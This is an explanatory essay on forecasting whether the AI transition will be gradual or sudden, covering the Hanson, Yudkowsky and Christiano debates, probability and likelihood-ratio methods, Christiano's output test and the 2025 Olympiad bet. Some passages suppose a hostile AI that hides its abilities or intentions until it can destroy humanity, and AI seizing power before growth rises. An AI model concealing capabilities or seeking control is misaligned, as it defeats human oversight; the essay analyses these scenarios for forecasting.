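# Forecasting the AI Transition: Can We Know Beforehand Whether It Will Be Gradual or Sudden, and How Should an Unknown Date Be Treated?

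## What do forecasters mean by a gradual or a sudden AI transition?

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to bring about that transition. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, with estimates from a few years to a few centuries, and about what the lead-up will look like. Some expect weaker systems to visibly remake the economy over several years first, while others expect life to go on much as usual until a decisive change over a short period.

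Forecasters distinguish timelines from takeoff. A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, best given as probabilities over many dates. Takeoff is the course of events from AI that matters somewhat to AI that far exceeds human ability. In a gradual takeoff, called slow, soft or smooth in older writing, weaker systems visibly transform the world before the most powerful ones exist. In a sudden takeoff, also called fast, hard or sharp, the decisive change comes with little visible transformation before it. Some people expect neither. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of how writers have used the word, includes a "no takeoff" position, whose holders doubt that AI will ever push world economic growth to something like 30% a year.

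### Date and shape

The terms make it easy to confuse the two questions. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that readers take "slow takeoff" as a claim about distant dates. It traces the confusion to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who popularised the term and happened to expect both a later arrival and a smoother approach. But an early or a late arrival could each coherently be either gradual or sudden.

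A transition can be both soon and gradual. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. If AI reached the 20% mark in 2028, the process would end by about 2032, and the public could follow it in the news as it happened.

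The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the starkest version of a transition that is both soon and sudden in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). In his version, economic growth stays at about 5% a year until a superintelligent system kills everyone within seconds. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his dispute with Christiano, Yudkowsky has said in earnest that this might happen before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

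In *AI Risk Again*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a late and gradual transition. He writes that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition some time in the next few centuries. It would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

A transition can be both late and sudden. A commenter on the essay about the word "slow" gave an example in which training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴ computing operations and training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³. Both figures are enormous, so the wait is long, but they differ by a factor of only about three, so perhaps a single year separates the two systems. The commenter added that "late" depends on when the forecaster is writing. A short takeoff ending before 2029 is early for someone writing now but would have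 been late for someone writing in 2000.

When the transition happens and how gradual it is are separate questions, but an answer to one can shift the answer to the other. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, since useful weaker systems have to come before the powerful ones. Yudkowsky objected that this treats the date of superintelligence as fixed whichever view is right. In Yudkowsky's drawing, the gradual curve starts to climb a little before the sudden one peaks, and reaches its own peak later. The essay on terminology tentatively argues the opposite, that a smooth takeoff would finish at an earlier date, because AI that helps with AI research from the start speeds up everything after it. Whether a gradual takeoff makes the transition earlier or later therefore depends on what a forecaster holds constant.

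### From the 2008 debate to "Takeoff speeds"

The dispute took its modern form in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. In Hanson's summary of the opposing position, a machine can rewrite its own code and gets better at doing so as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky was less committed to a timescale of days. In a list of his positions posted near the end of the debate, he wrote that a foom lasting two years would support the argument just as well.

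Hanson did not expect one project, or a small set of them, to outstrip the rest of the world. The catalogue of definitions notes that this was not a forecast of slow change, since Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. So when the two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, the motion was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

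Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Hanson had assumed that the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano then took up the gradualist case. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration, and counts the transition as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Its main disagreement with the sudden view is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, whereas much of the 2008 debate was about what a machine could do once it began improving itself. When debating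 Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Because of this history, forecasters now use the same word for very different speeds. Christiano would call a four-year doubling of world output "slow", Bostrom would call it "moderate", and most economists would find it astonishing.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

In the simplest sense, a transition is sudden if little time passes between its starting point and its end point. People disagree about both points. Bostrom measures from roughly human-level AI to a system vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect, while Davidson starts when AI can do a fifth of all jobs. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* also distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. If companies are slow to adopt new systems, or regulators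 are slow to permit them, capabilities could improve quickly while economic figures barely change.

"Sudden" can also mean a jump in measured progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress, and states its size in years. Suppose the best score on a test has doubled every two years, and a new system then scores eight times as high as the previous one. Three doublings would normally take six years, so the jump equals about six years of progress.

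Whether a jump appears depends on the measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, though a graph of IQ on a logarithmic scale would show a straight line throughout. Whether a jump appears also depends on how far back one looks. The catalogue of definitions points out that anyone who projected the technological progress of the 1700s into the 1800s would have guessed much too low, because they would have left out the Industrial Revolution.

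The remaining meaning is concentration, in which one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world. This was central to the 2008 debate, whose participants called it a "local" foom. Some people still prefer to focus on it. Another commenter on the essay about terminology finds "smooth" and "sharp" too abstract, and would rather ask whether takeoff will happen inside a single AI, company or country, or across many.

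Any of these can occur without the others. The late and sudden scenario above has a short duration but no jump, since ordinary growth in computing carries AI past both thresholds. Yudkowsky's two-year foom is concentrated but far too long to count as fast on Bostrom's scale. If a laboratory published a simple trick that made every AI system much more capable overnight, there would be a jump but no leader. Two forecasters who expect a "fast takeoff" may agree about very little, which is why some comments under that essay propose dropping the adjectives and stating a start, an end and a number of months.

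### Why the shape matters

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes what would follow from a gradual transition. People would see that something enormous was under way before it became dangerous, researchers could test AIs somewhat below human level and learn from how they behave, and governments would have time to get involved. Early mistakes would be survivable, but nobody would be in charge, because the outcome would emerge from competition among many firms and states. In a sudden transition, researchers would have to work out how to control a powerful AI in advance and without trial runs, and whoever built the first one would largely decide what happened next. People therefore have more reason to work on policy and institutions if they expect a gradual transition, and more reason to get the technical details right ahead of time if they expect a sudden one.

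The choice of scenario also affects whether work on AI risk is urgent. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson wrote that, as far as he could tell, the foom scenario was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now, and that hardly anyone was examining how likely it was. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents an argument, which it associates with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. If so, it might be worth accepting an earlier takeoff to get a slower one.

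How much warning a takeoff would give is a separate question. Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson said that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that a single project could perhaps keep its secret for two years. In 2021 he added that an AI able to hide most of its intentions, but not all of them, would have reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide them completely. Gradual progress in ability helps safety researchers only to the extent that weaker systems show what they can do.

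### Probabilities for an unknown date

Nobody knows when the transition will come, so a useful timeline is a probability distribution, which divides a total probability of 100% among the possible dates. Here is an invented example, written as if made at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Chance in the period if it has not come earlier |
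|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2037–2046 | 25% | 55% | 36% |
| 2047–2056 | 15% | 70% | 33% |
| 2057–2126 | 20% | 90% | 67% |
| Later or never | 10% | | |

The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. Here it falls around the end of 2044, if the 25% for that decade is spread evenly. The mode is the most probable single period, which among the listed decades is the first, 2027–2036. Both correctly summarize the same beliefs, and a headline could quote either. The 80% interval runs from 2030, by which the chance of arrival is 10%, to 2126, by which it is 90%. Real forecasts are this broad too. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science, and he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

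The last column of the table shows how the outlook changes as time passes without an arrival. The yearly version of this is the hazard rate, the chance that the transition arrives in the next year given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% every year. The chance that the transition comes in the first year is 5%. The chance that it comes in the second is 5% of the remaining 95%, or 4.75%, and the chance keeps falling with each later year. The next year is therefore always the most probable single year, although the median arrival is in the fourteenth year.

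Forecasters can update these numbers using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The method applies to the shape of the transition as well as its date. Suppose a forecaster gives the sudden view one chance in three, as Christiano does, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the gradual view. The forecaster also thinks a year of 10% world economic growth before superhuman AI is 80% likely if the gradual view is right and 10% likely if the sudden view is right. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so seeing such a year would multiply the odds by 8, to 16 to 1, or a 94% probability for the gradual view.

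Forecasters sometimes count evidence in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 and two bits a ratio of 4. Bits from independent observations add up, and an observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses provides zero bits. If superhuman AI arrived with no such year of growth before it, that would have a probability of 90% under the sudden view and 20% under the gradual view. The ratio is 4.5, or a little over two bits in favour of the sudden view. But nobody can make this observation until superhuman AI exists, and until then a run of ordinary years fits a sudden transition and a later gradual one equally well.

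## What would each kind of transition look like beforehand?

People who hold the gradual view expect a lot to happen before the most powerful AI exists, including very large AI revenues and a visible rise in world economic growth. People who hold the sudden view think that some of this might happen but that the decisive change could also come without it.

### A slightly worse version comes first

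Christiano points out that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly less powerful one first. He argues that this lesser AI would also transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The extremely powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing quickly.

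The profit motive supports the argument. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, Christiano reasons, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and enjoyed six months of enormous profits. The stronger system would come first only if investors missed that opportunity. He also expects an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he says that if some system could take off in a day, one built years earlier could have taken off in a month, so the earlier system would have taken off first.

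Christiano also expected coding assistants to start out poor, get slightly better, and speed up programming a great deal well before the end of the transition. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development in 2021, and expected this to reach something like trillions. He thought Google and its peers might grow to 10–20% of the US economy; Google alone was then about 1%. He also expected chip manufacturing to expand massively and speculative investment in AI companies to pay for much of the research.

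The argument depends on two claims: that a weaker version comes first, and that it has nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky largely accepts the first, and most of his replies are about the second.

### Why a weaker version might change very little

Some inventions do almost nothing until they are complete. Yudkowsky's main example is the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago. He says an almost-critical reactor preceded the critical one by only about an hour. A reactor's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. Over 10,000 generations, a chain reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size at a factor of 0.999 but grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001, though the two factors differ by only 0.2%. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

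He also gives less technical examples. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. So an AI with 95% of the necessary technology might have far less than 10% of the effect.

Christiano replies that individual projects make jumps like this all the time, but that the best system in a field rarely does, because the people working on it have already found the easy improvements. He argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, progressed rapidly because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by single programmers, and that nobody could repeat this in an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky answers that the money may go to the wrong place. Plenty of people were spending money on vehicles when the Wright brothers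 built their plane. Similarly, the decisive AI system could be a strange prototype outside the mainstream of a trillion-dollar industry. Historical data can partly show how often past technologies have jumped, but not whether investors are overlooking something now.

Yudkowsky also argues that progress tends to look smooth only in hindsight. Whatever happens, he expects people to find earlier systems that resembled the decisive one and conclude that it had precedents. In his view, AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. A forecaster has to choose beforehand whether to chart techniques or results, and only the chart of techniques would look smooth. Christiano doubts this account of AlphaGo. He expects that playing strength plotted against research spending would roughly follow the trend, though he admits that he does not know the history in much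 detail.

Even if AI improves smoothly, regulation could keep that from showing up in economic statistics. Designing a vaccine can take a day, while getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Yudkowsky says the same of houses and aeroplanes, whose costs he attributes mainly to regulation. He expects AI to have little economic effect until it is clever enough to get around the rules. Christiano thinks AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build them, but he finds it improbable that the whole world would.

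A capable system might also hide its ability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines a hostile AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best strategy is to spend a year pretending to be less intelligent than it is. During that year, its growth would look slower than it really was. Yudkowsky suggests that the people running an AI could also keep quiet about a system whose abilities would attract unwelcome attention but were not yet good enough to achieve what they wanted.

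Regulation and concealment would make a gradual transition look sudden to outsiders, though people inside an AI laboratory might see steady progress. If AI has a threshold like a reactor's, even they could be surprised.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The most disputed example is human evolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little about how the animals lived, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI progress is similar, several increases in model size might bring modest improvements, and the next might bring an AI that can take over the world.

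The essay also scales the timing of human evolution to AI research. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. AI research began around 1955, and 1.4% of its history is about one year. That would leave little time for weaker AIs to transform the economy. The essay calls this comparison unlikely and forced, since nothing suggests that evolution and AI research move at proportional speeds.

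Christiano answers that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for abilities that had little to do with doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at those things could therefore go unused for a very long time. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so if a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will probably make it as soon as they can. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When the company opens one, sales leap, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious.

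Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select humans for doing science either. It selected them for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He argues that because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a few changes to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to open up many abilities at once, and AI developers might come across a change of that kind. He concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability.

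The evolutionary record supports Yudkowsky's claim that small changes to a mind can have enormous effects, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers will find such a change before less capable systems have spread through the economy. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, then a leading language model, as general in a "weirdly shallow" way. He could not rule out that shallow systems would have huge effects, though he saw no particular reason to expect it. Language models have since become a large industry, which makes such effects more plausible.

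### The output test

The two sides could apply Christiano's test to the same statistics. The transition counts as gradual only if a four-year doubling of world output is complete before the first one-year doubling begins. The four years must end first because output also doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling, so every sudden transition would otherwise count as gradual. Christiano expects the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

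| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 22 years, as at present | 3.2% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World economic growth is far below the speeds in the test. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projects growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the following two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output takes almost 23 years to double.

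The OECD credits the boom in AI investment with some of this growth. It estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Even if the full 0.6 points raised output growth from 3.3% to 3.9%, output would still take about 18 years to double. Fewer than 10% of people use AI intensively at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their business around it.

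Even if AI progresses steadily, the transition might not pass Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could grow smoothly for years as a tiny part of the economy and noticeably raise total output only when it was about to transform everything. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI output is added to human output. The table below applies it to two AI growth rates. Human output grows by 3% a year and equals 100 when the first one-year doubling begins.

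| | AI output triples each year | AI output quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| AI output when the one-year doubling begins | 97 | 48.5 |
| Total output at that point | 197 | 148.5 |
| Total output one year later | 394 | 297 |
| Total output four years before that point | 90 | 89 |
| Growth over those four years | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Result of the test | Gradual | Sudden |

AI output follows a smooth curve in both columns, with no jump or secret discovery. The dividing line in this model is a little above threefold growth per year, and Christiano thought AI's economic output was already growing faster than that.

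Christiano gave several reasons why the real transition might be slower than the model suggests. Humans and AIs may produce more together than they would separately, computers and factories take time to build, and investment cannot keep growing at its recent pace forever. The transition might also be faster, because AI companies might put most of their AI labour into AI research, where it could speed up progress long before AI matched the output of the whole human workforce. Christiano put the chance of a transition that his own test would call sudden at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote *Takeoff speeds*. Most of that probability was for transitions close to the dividing line, and he gave less than 10% to a jump out of nowhere. A transition could therefore count as sudden under his test without showing that Yudkowsky was right about how AI works.

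### When the test can give a verdict

If the transition is gradual, people could find out while it is still under way. Suppose the world economy grows 10% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 22% in 2029 and 30% in 2030. Output would have doubled by the end of 2030, before any single year of 100% growth, and the gradual view would have proved correct. People would have strong evidence well before then. Christiano suggested a single year of 10% growth as an earlier sign. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from a bad year, such as a pandemic recovery, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

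The sudden view cannot be confirmed this early, since ordinary growth is also consistent with a later gradual transition. Even after the jump began, a full year might pass before output doubled and the test formally failed. In Yudkowsky's scenario, everyone would be dead by then. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty when the two discussed a bet, since Yudkowsky could not collect until the world ended. Yudkowsky then asked for an earlier sign of a sudden transition. Christiano suggested that AI might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or jump suddenly in an area that people cared about, though Yudkowsky did not seem to expect many such jumps. Yudkowsky said that in some scenarios Christiano might be able to concede about six months before the end.

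AI revenue could be an earlier indicator than world output, because it can grow a hundredfold without changing the world total much. In his reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano wrote that the size of AI revenue before transformative AI was probably the biggest question. He thought a gradual transition was very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the result would depend heavily on how investors valued AI's future. At the time, he guessed that revenue was in the billions.

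Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Axios (2026) put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers, at about $120 billion in July. World output is more than $100 trillion, so the industry's revenue is less than 0.2% of it. The industry's revenue would pass $10 trillion in about six years if it doubled every year, or in less than four if it tripled every year.

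Gradualists sometimes turn figures like these into a likelihood ratio. Suppose the sudden view implies that AI revenue before the jump could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue of $175 billion is already about 71% of the way through that range on a log scale, so under the sudden view it had about a 29% chance of getting this high. If the gradual view made this level practically certain, the odds in its favour would rise by a factor of about 3.4. That factor depends on the assumed range, and would be about 2.5 if the upper limit were $100 trillion.

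People who expect a sudden transition can object that their view implies no such range. They may think that today's AI is a different kind of technology from the one that will matter, and that it could become as important as the internet before levelling off. Yudkowsky, for example, said in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI had produced self-driving cars, much better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions, but nothing close to general intelligence. Revenue of $175 billion is therefore only modest evidence against him, though tens of trillions would be much harder to reconcile with a world that barely changes before the jump.

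### Losing control before growth rises

Some forecasters who worry about AI risk think world output is the wrong thing to measure. They care most about when people lose most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe, which could happen years before growth accelerates. Raising world output requires designing new products, building factories and persuading firms to change how they work. An AI, or a group of people using one, might need much less time to gain political or military power. It might only have to persuade officials to ignore the people warning about it.

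Control could be lost while economic growth remained ordinary if the best AI systems were expensive or secret. An AI that needed $10,000 of computing for each hour of thought would be too expensive to replace most workers, but a government or political faction could still afford to use it for strategy. Rival states might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling them. If the economy later doubled in four years, the transition would count as gradual under the test, even though control had been lost with little warning.

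European colonial expansion is a possible precedent for a shift in power that comes before faster world economic growth. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not begin to grow much faster until the nineteenth century. The comparison is weaker for individual countries. The population of what is now the United Kingdom rose from about 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, much faster than in the previous five centuries. Someone watching the leading countries could have noticed a change well before it was clear in world totals.

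Output statistics can also miss changes in what AI makes possible. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on goods whose prices stay the same, and they buy the two in fixed proportions. The same money then buys about 82% more. If AI made the first group of goods 10,000 times cheaper instead, the gain would be just under 100%.

Critics of the output test prefer to look at conditions just before people could lose control. They would call the transition more gradual the more of these conditions hold: smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one, the most important AIs are varied rather than all copies of one model, the public and governments are worried, many projects are near the front, and much else in the world is changing quickly. They consider the share prices of AI companies a better indicator than world output,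 though still not a very good one.

These conditions are closer to what people preparing for AI need to know, but they are harder to score. Two observers could read the same news and disagree about whether governments were worried enough to meet the condition. Some, such as the number of companies near the front, are visible years before output could double. But a field with many competitors today could have a single leader by the time control was at stake.

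## What did the two sides learn when they tried to bet?

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions they disagreed on and found very few. Yudkowsky had said that events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 kept surprising people who reasoned as Christiano did. Christiano disagreed and said that anyone who claims a better track record has to state some predictions in advance. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose. His suggestions included the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the price of computing, and what a third person would think in five years about machine learning's progress.

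### Why they agreed about the near future

The main obstacle to a bet was that Christiano and Yudkowsky both predicted the next few years by extending existing trends, as people with good records in forecasting tournaments usually do. If Christiano forecast that computer chips would stay on trend for three more years, Yudkowsky would forecast the same. This came out in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

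Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward but could not say which. He said that in 2015 he could not have picked out Go as one of them, so he would have needed to bet on a whole portfolio of trends. Christiano was willing to make such a bet if Yudkowsky could put a number on how much would break. Yudkowsky said he did not think he knew the numbers, and that he might turn down even a portfolio bet.

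Christiano replied that if their methods agreed on every question until the transition, neither of them could claim the better record. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's appeal to AlphaGo, but it also limits what Christiano can claim, because a trend that continues is no evidence for the gradual view if Yudkowsky would also have predicted it.

Yudkowsky did offer one general forecast, that the time between an AI first performing a task competently and surpassing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano also expected the progression to take years rather than decades, and asked for specific figures. Yudkowsky worried that someone would then collect the data, find that these periods had been shrinking all along, and give Christiano another trend to extend.

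They also cared about different quantities. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano guessed that the value of Codex, then OpenAI's new programming model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if large numbers of programmers adopted it within two. He might have bet against Christiano's curve, but Christiano wanted to bet on whether the value would land above or below a threshold, since only a big jump would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also pointed out that competition could keep a product's earnings far below its value to users, so even a large technical advance might barely show in revenue.

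By the end of that evening, Christiano had concluded that, given Yudkowsky's view of regulation, a model able to end the world could appear suddenly, but a very profitable one probably would not. Money had been their only general measure of whether an advance mattered, so most of the easily checked differences between their views disappeared.

Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast for some of Christiano's predictions. For example, Christiano predicted that Nvidia could not maintain its large markup on AI chips and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia went on to become the world's most valuable company, which showed that Christiano had been wrong to disagree with the stock market, but not that Yudkowsky had forecast better.

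### Signs that would come too late

Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: programmers as good as Mike Blume would earn $10 million a year, the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended, or somebody would spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano replied in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he did not know what kind of programmer Blume was but never expected many to earn that much. He also did not expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until people had already faced the danger of AI with the wrong goals. He was happy to bet on the doubling and on weaker versions of the other two, such as a $1 billion training run. He thought events usually weaken a worldview modestly and seldom disprove it.

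Yudkowsky could not collect on the doubling until the world ended, so Christiano suggested paying him once it looked too late for four years of rapid growth. A year of 50% growth straight after a year of less than 10% could trigger the payment, for example. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the conditions were fairly arbitrary and the payment would still come right before the end. Money would be worth little to the winner by then. Christiano said a bet for dollars would require him to weigh what dollars were worth in each outcome, which is a reason to bet for credibility instead.

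Yudkowsky was more precise about spending. He said that if particular projects to build general AI passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to think the world looked at least a little like Christiano's. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. That would be more than four bits of evidence, but it would probably come late. Christiano put the cost of the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, at roughly $10 trillion. He had seen Yudkowsky's figure before giving his own, so the match means little.

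Early signs for Yudkowsky's view were harder to find. Christiano suggested AI that looked very smart but added little economic value, and low overall growth of the AI industry. Cotra suggested sharp upward breaks on benchmarks, especially in the relation between a model's size and its performance. Christiano agreed that any big break of that kind would be significant. But he already expected occasional innovations worth as much as a tenfold increase in model size, so they would have to count them.

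Some apparent tests could not distinguish the two views because both men ruled out the same outcome. Neither expected an AI to pass a properly run Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person, while the economy carried on as usual. Christiano expected output to double over four years before that happened, while Yudkowsky expected the world to end first.

Christiano named some things he thought would not happen before a four-year doubling, including factories that could build factories in under two years and automated researchers that could run 2020-style machine-learning experiments without human input. No such doubling is under way, so an AI that could do such research unaided would now count against his prediction.

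### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement that a set date would settle. It was about how well AI would do by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which high-school students attempt six problems over two days. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI suddenly became good at proving theorems. Christiano said he would be, but he raised his probabilities considerably after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He ended at 8% for an AI winning gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be technically able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano invited him to go higher and, when he did not, treated the figure as exactly 16%.

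| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour | 1 bit |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 1.095 in Christiano's favour | 0.13 bits |

An observer who began at even odds would favor Yudkowsky 2 to 1 after a gold medal, but would favor Christiano only about 1.1 to 1 without one. The shift toward Christiano would be small because both men thought gold was unlikely.

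Four such wins would take an observer from even odds to 16 to 1, so Yudkowsky would need at least five to reach 20 to 1, which takes 4.3 bits. He would also lose most of the bets along the way, even if his probabilities were perfect. At 16%, he gains one bit about once in six bets and loses 0.13 bits on each of the others, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits a bet. The two sides had found only one such bet, and at that average gain he would need nearly 90 independent ones to reach 20 to 1.

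Even a one-bit update may be too large. One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong, and suggested multiplying it by something like 1.05. Christiano agreed that observers could reasonably update very little. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while observers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and one gave 30% on intuition alone. A forecast of 30% would have scored almost two bits better than Christiano's 8% on a gold medal, without requiring any opinion about takeoff.

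Christiano said beforehand how he would change his mind if AI won gold. His probability of a sudden takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, because the result would be some evidence that engineering effort and social facts limit AI more than slow scaling does. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. These shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general.

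Yet he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. It provided little evidence about whether trends continue, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. It could not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving, or whether investors invest heavily in economically important AI before the transition, because theorem proving has little economic impact. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods.

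The medal threshold made the result depend partly on luck. Four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold, and certain kinds of problem are much easier for machines than for people. Christiano thought that a specialised program might have won gold on the 2015 exam without being able to solve very hard problems. He put the chance of a bronze or silver medal at 20%, and said in advance that such a result would not change his mind.

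### What the gold medal showed

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. A comment under Christiano's post reports that the prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's rule, so the 2025 result did not count against his 4% forecast.

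Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of progress in AI's mathematical ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems from 5 to 25 and the unsolved one 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Google's AlphaProof system had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, and another Google model had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest in May 2025. With no problem rated between 25 and 50, the new models could not show whether they could solve something slightly harder. Epoch AI did credit them with reliability, since each had a single attempt and produced five long proofs without a logical gap.

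Yudkowsky's win still stands. Epoch AI asked what the medal added to what people knew in the summer of 2025, while the bet tested forecasts that the two men had made more than three years earlier. By that summer, people had already learned much of the news from AlphaProof's four solved problems in 2024 and the result in May.

Christiano therefore lost his bet on an event that AI had approached in visible steps. He was wrong about how soon it would come, but that doesn't mean he was wrong to expect smooth progress. Still, prediction markets had put a low probability on gold that year, so the steps may look more regular now than they did at the time, as Yudkowsky's argument about hindsight would suggest.

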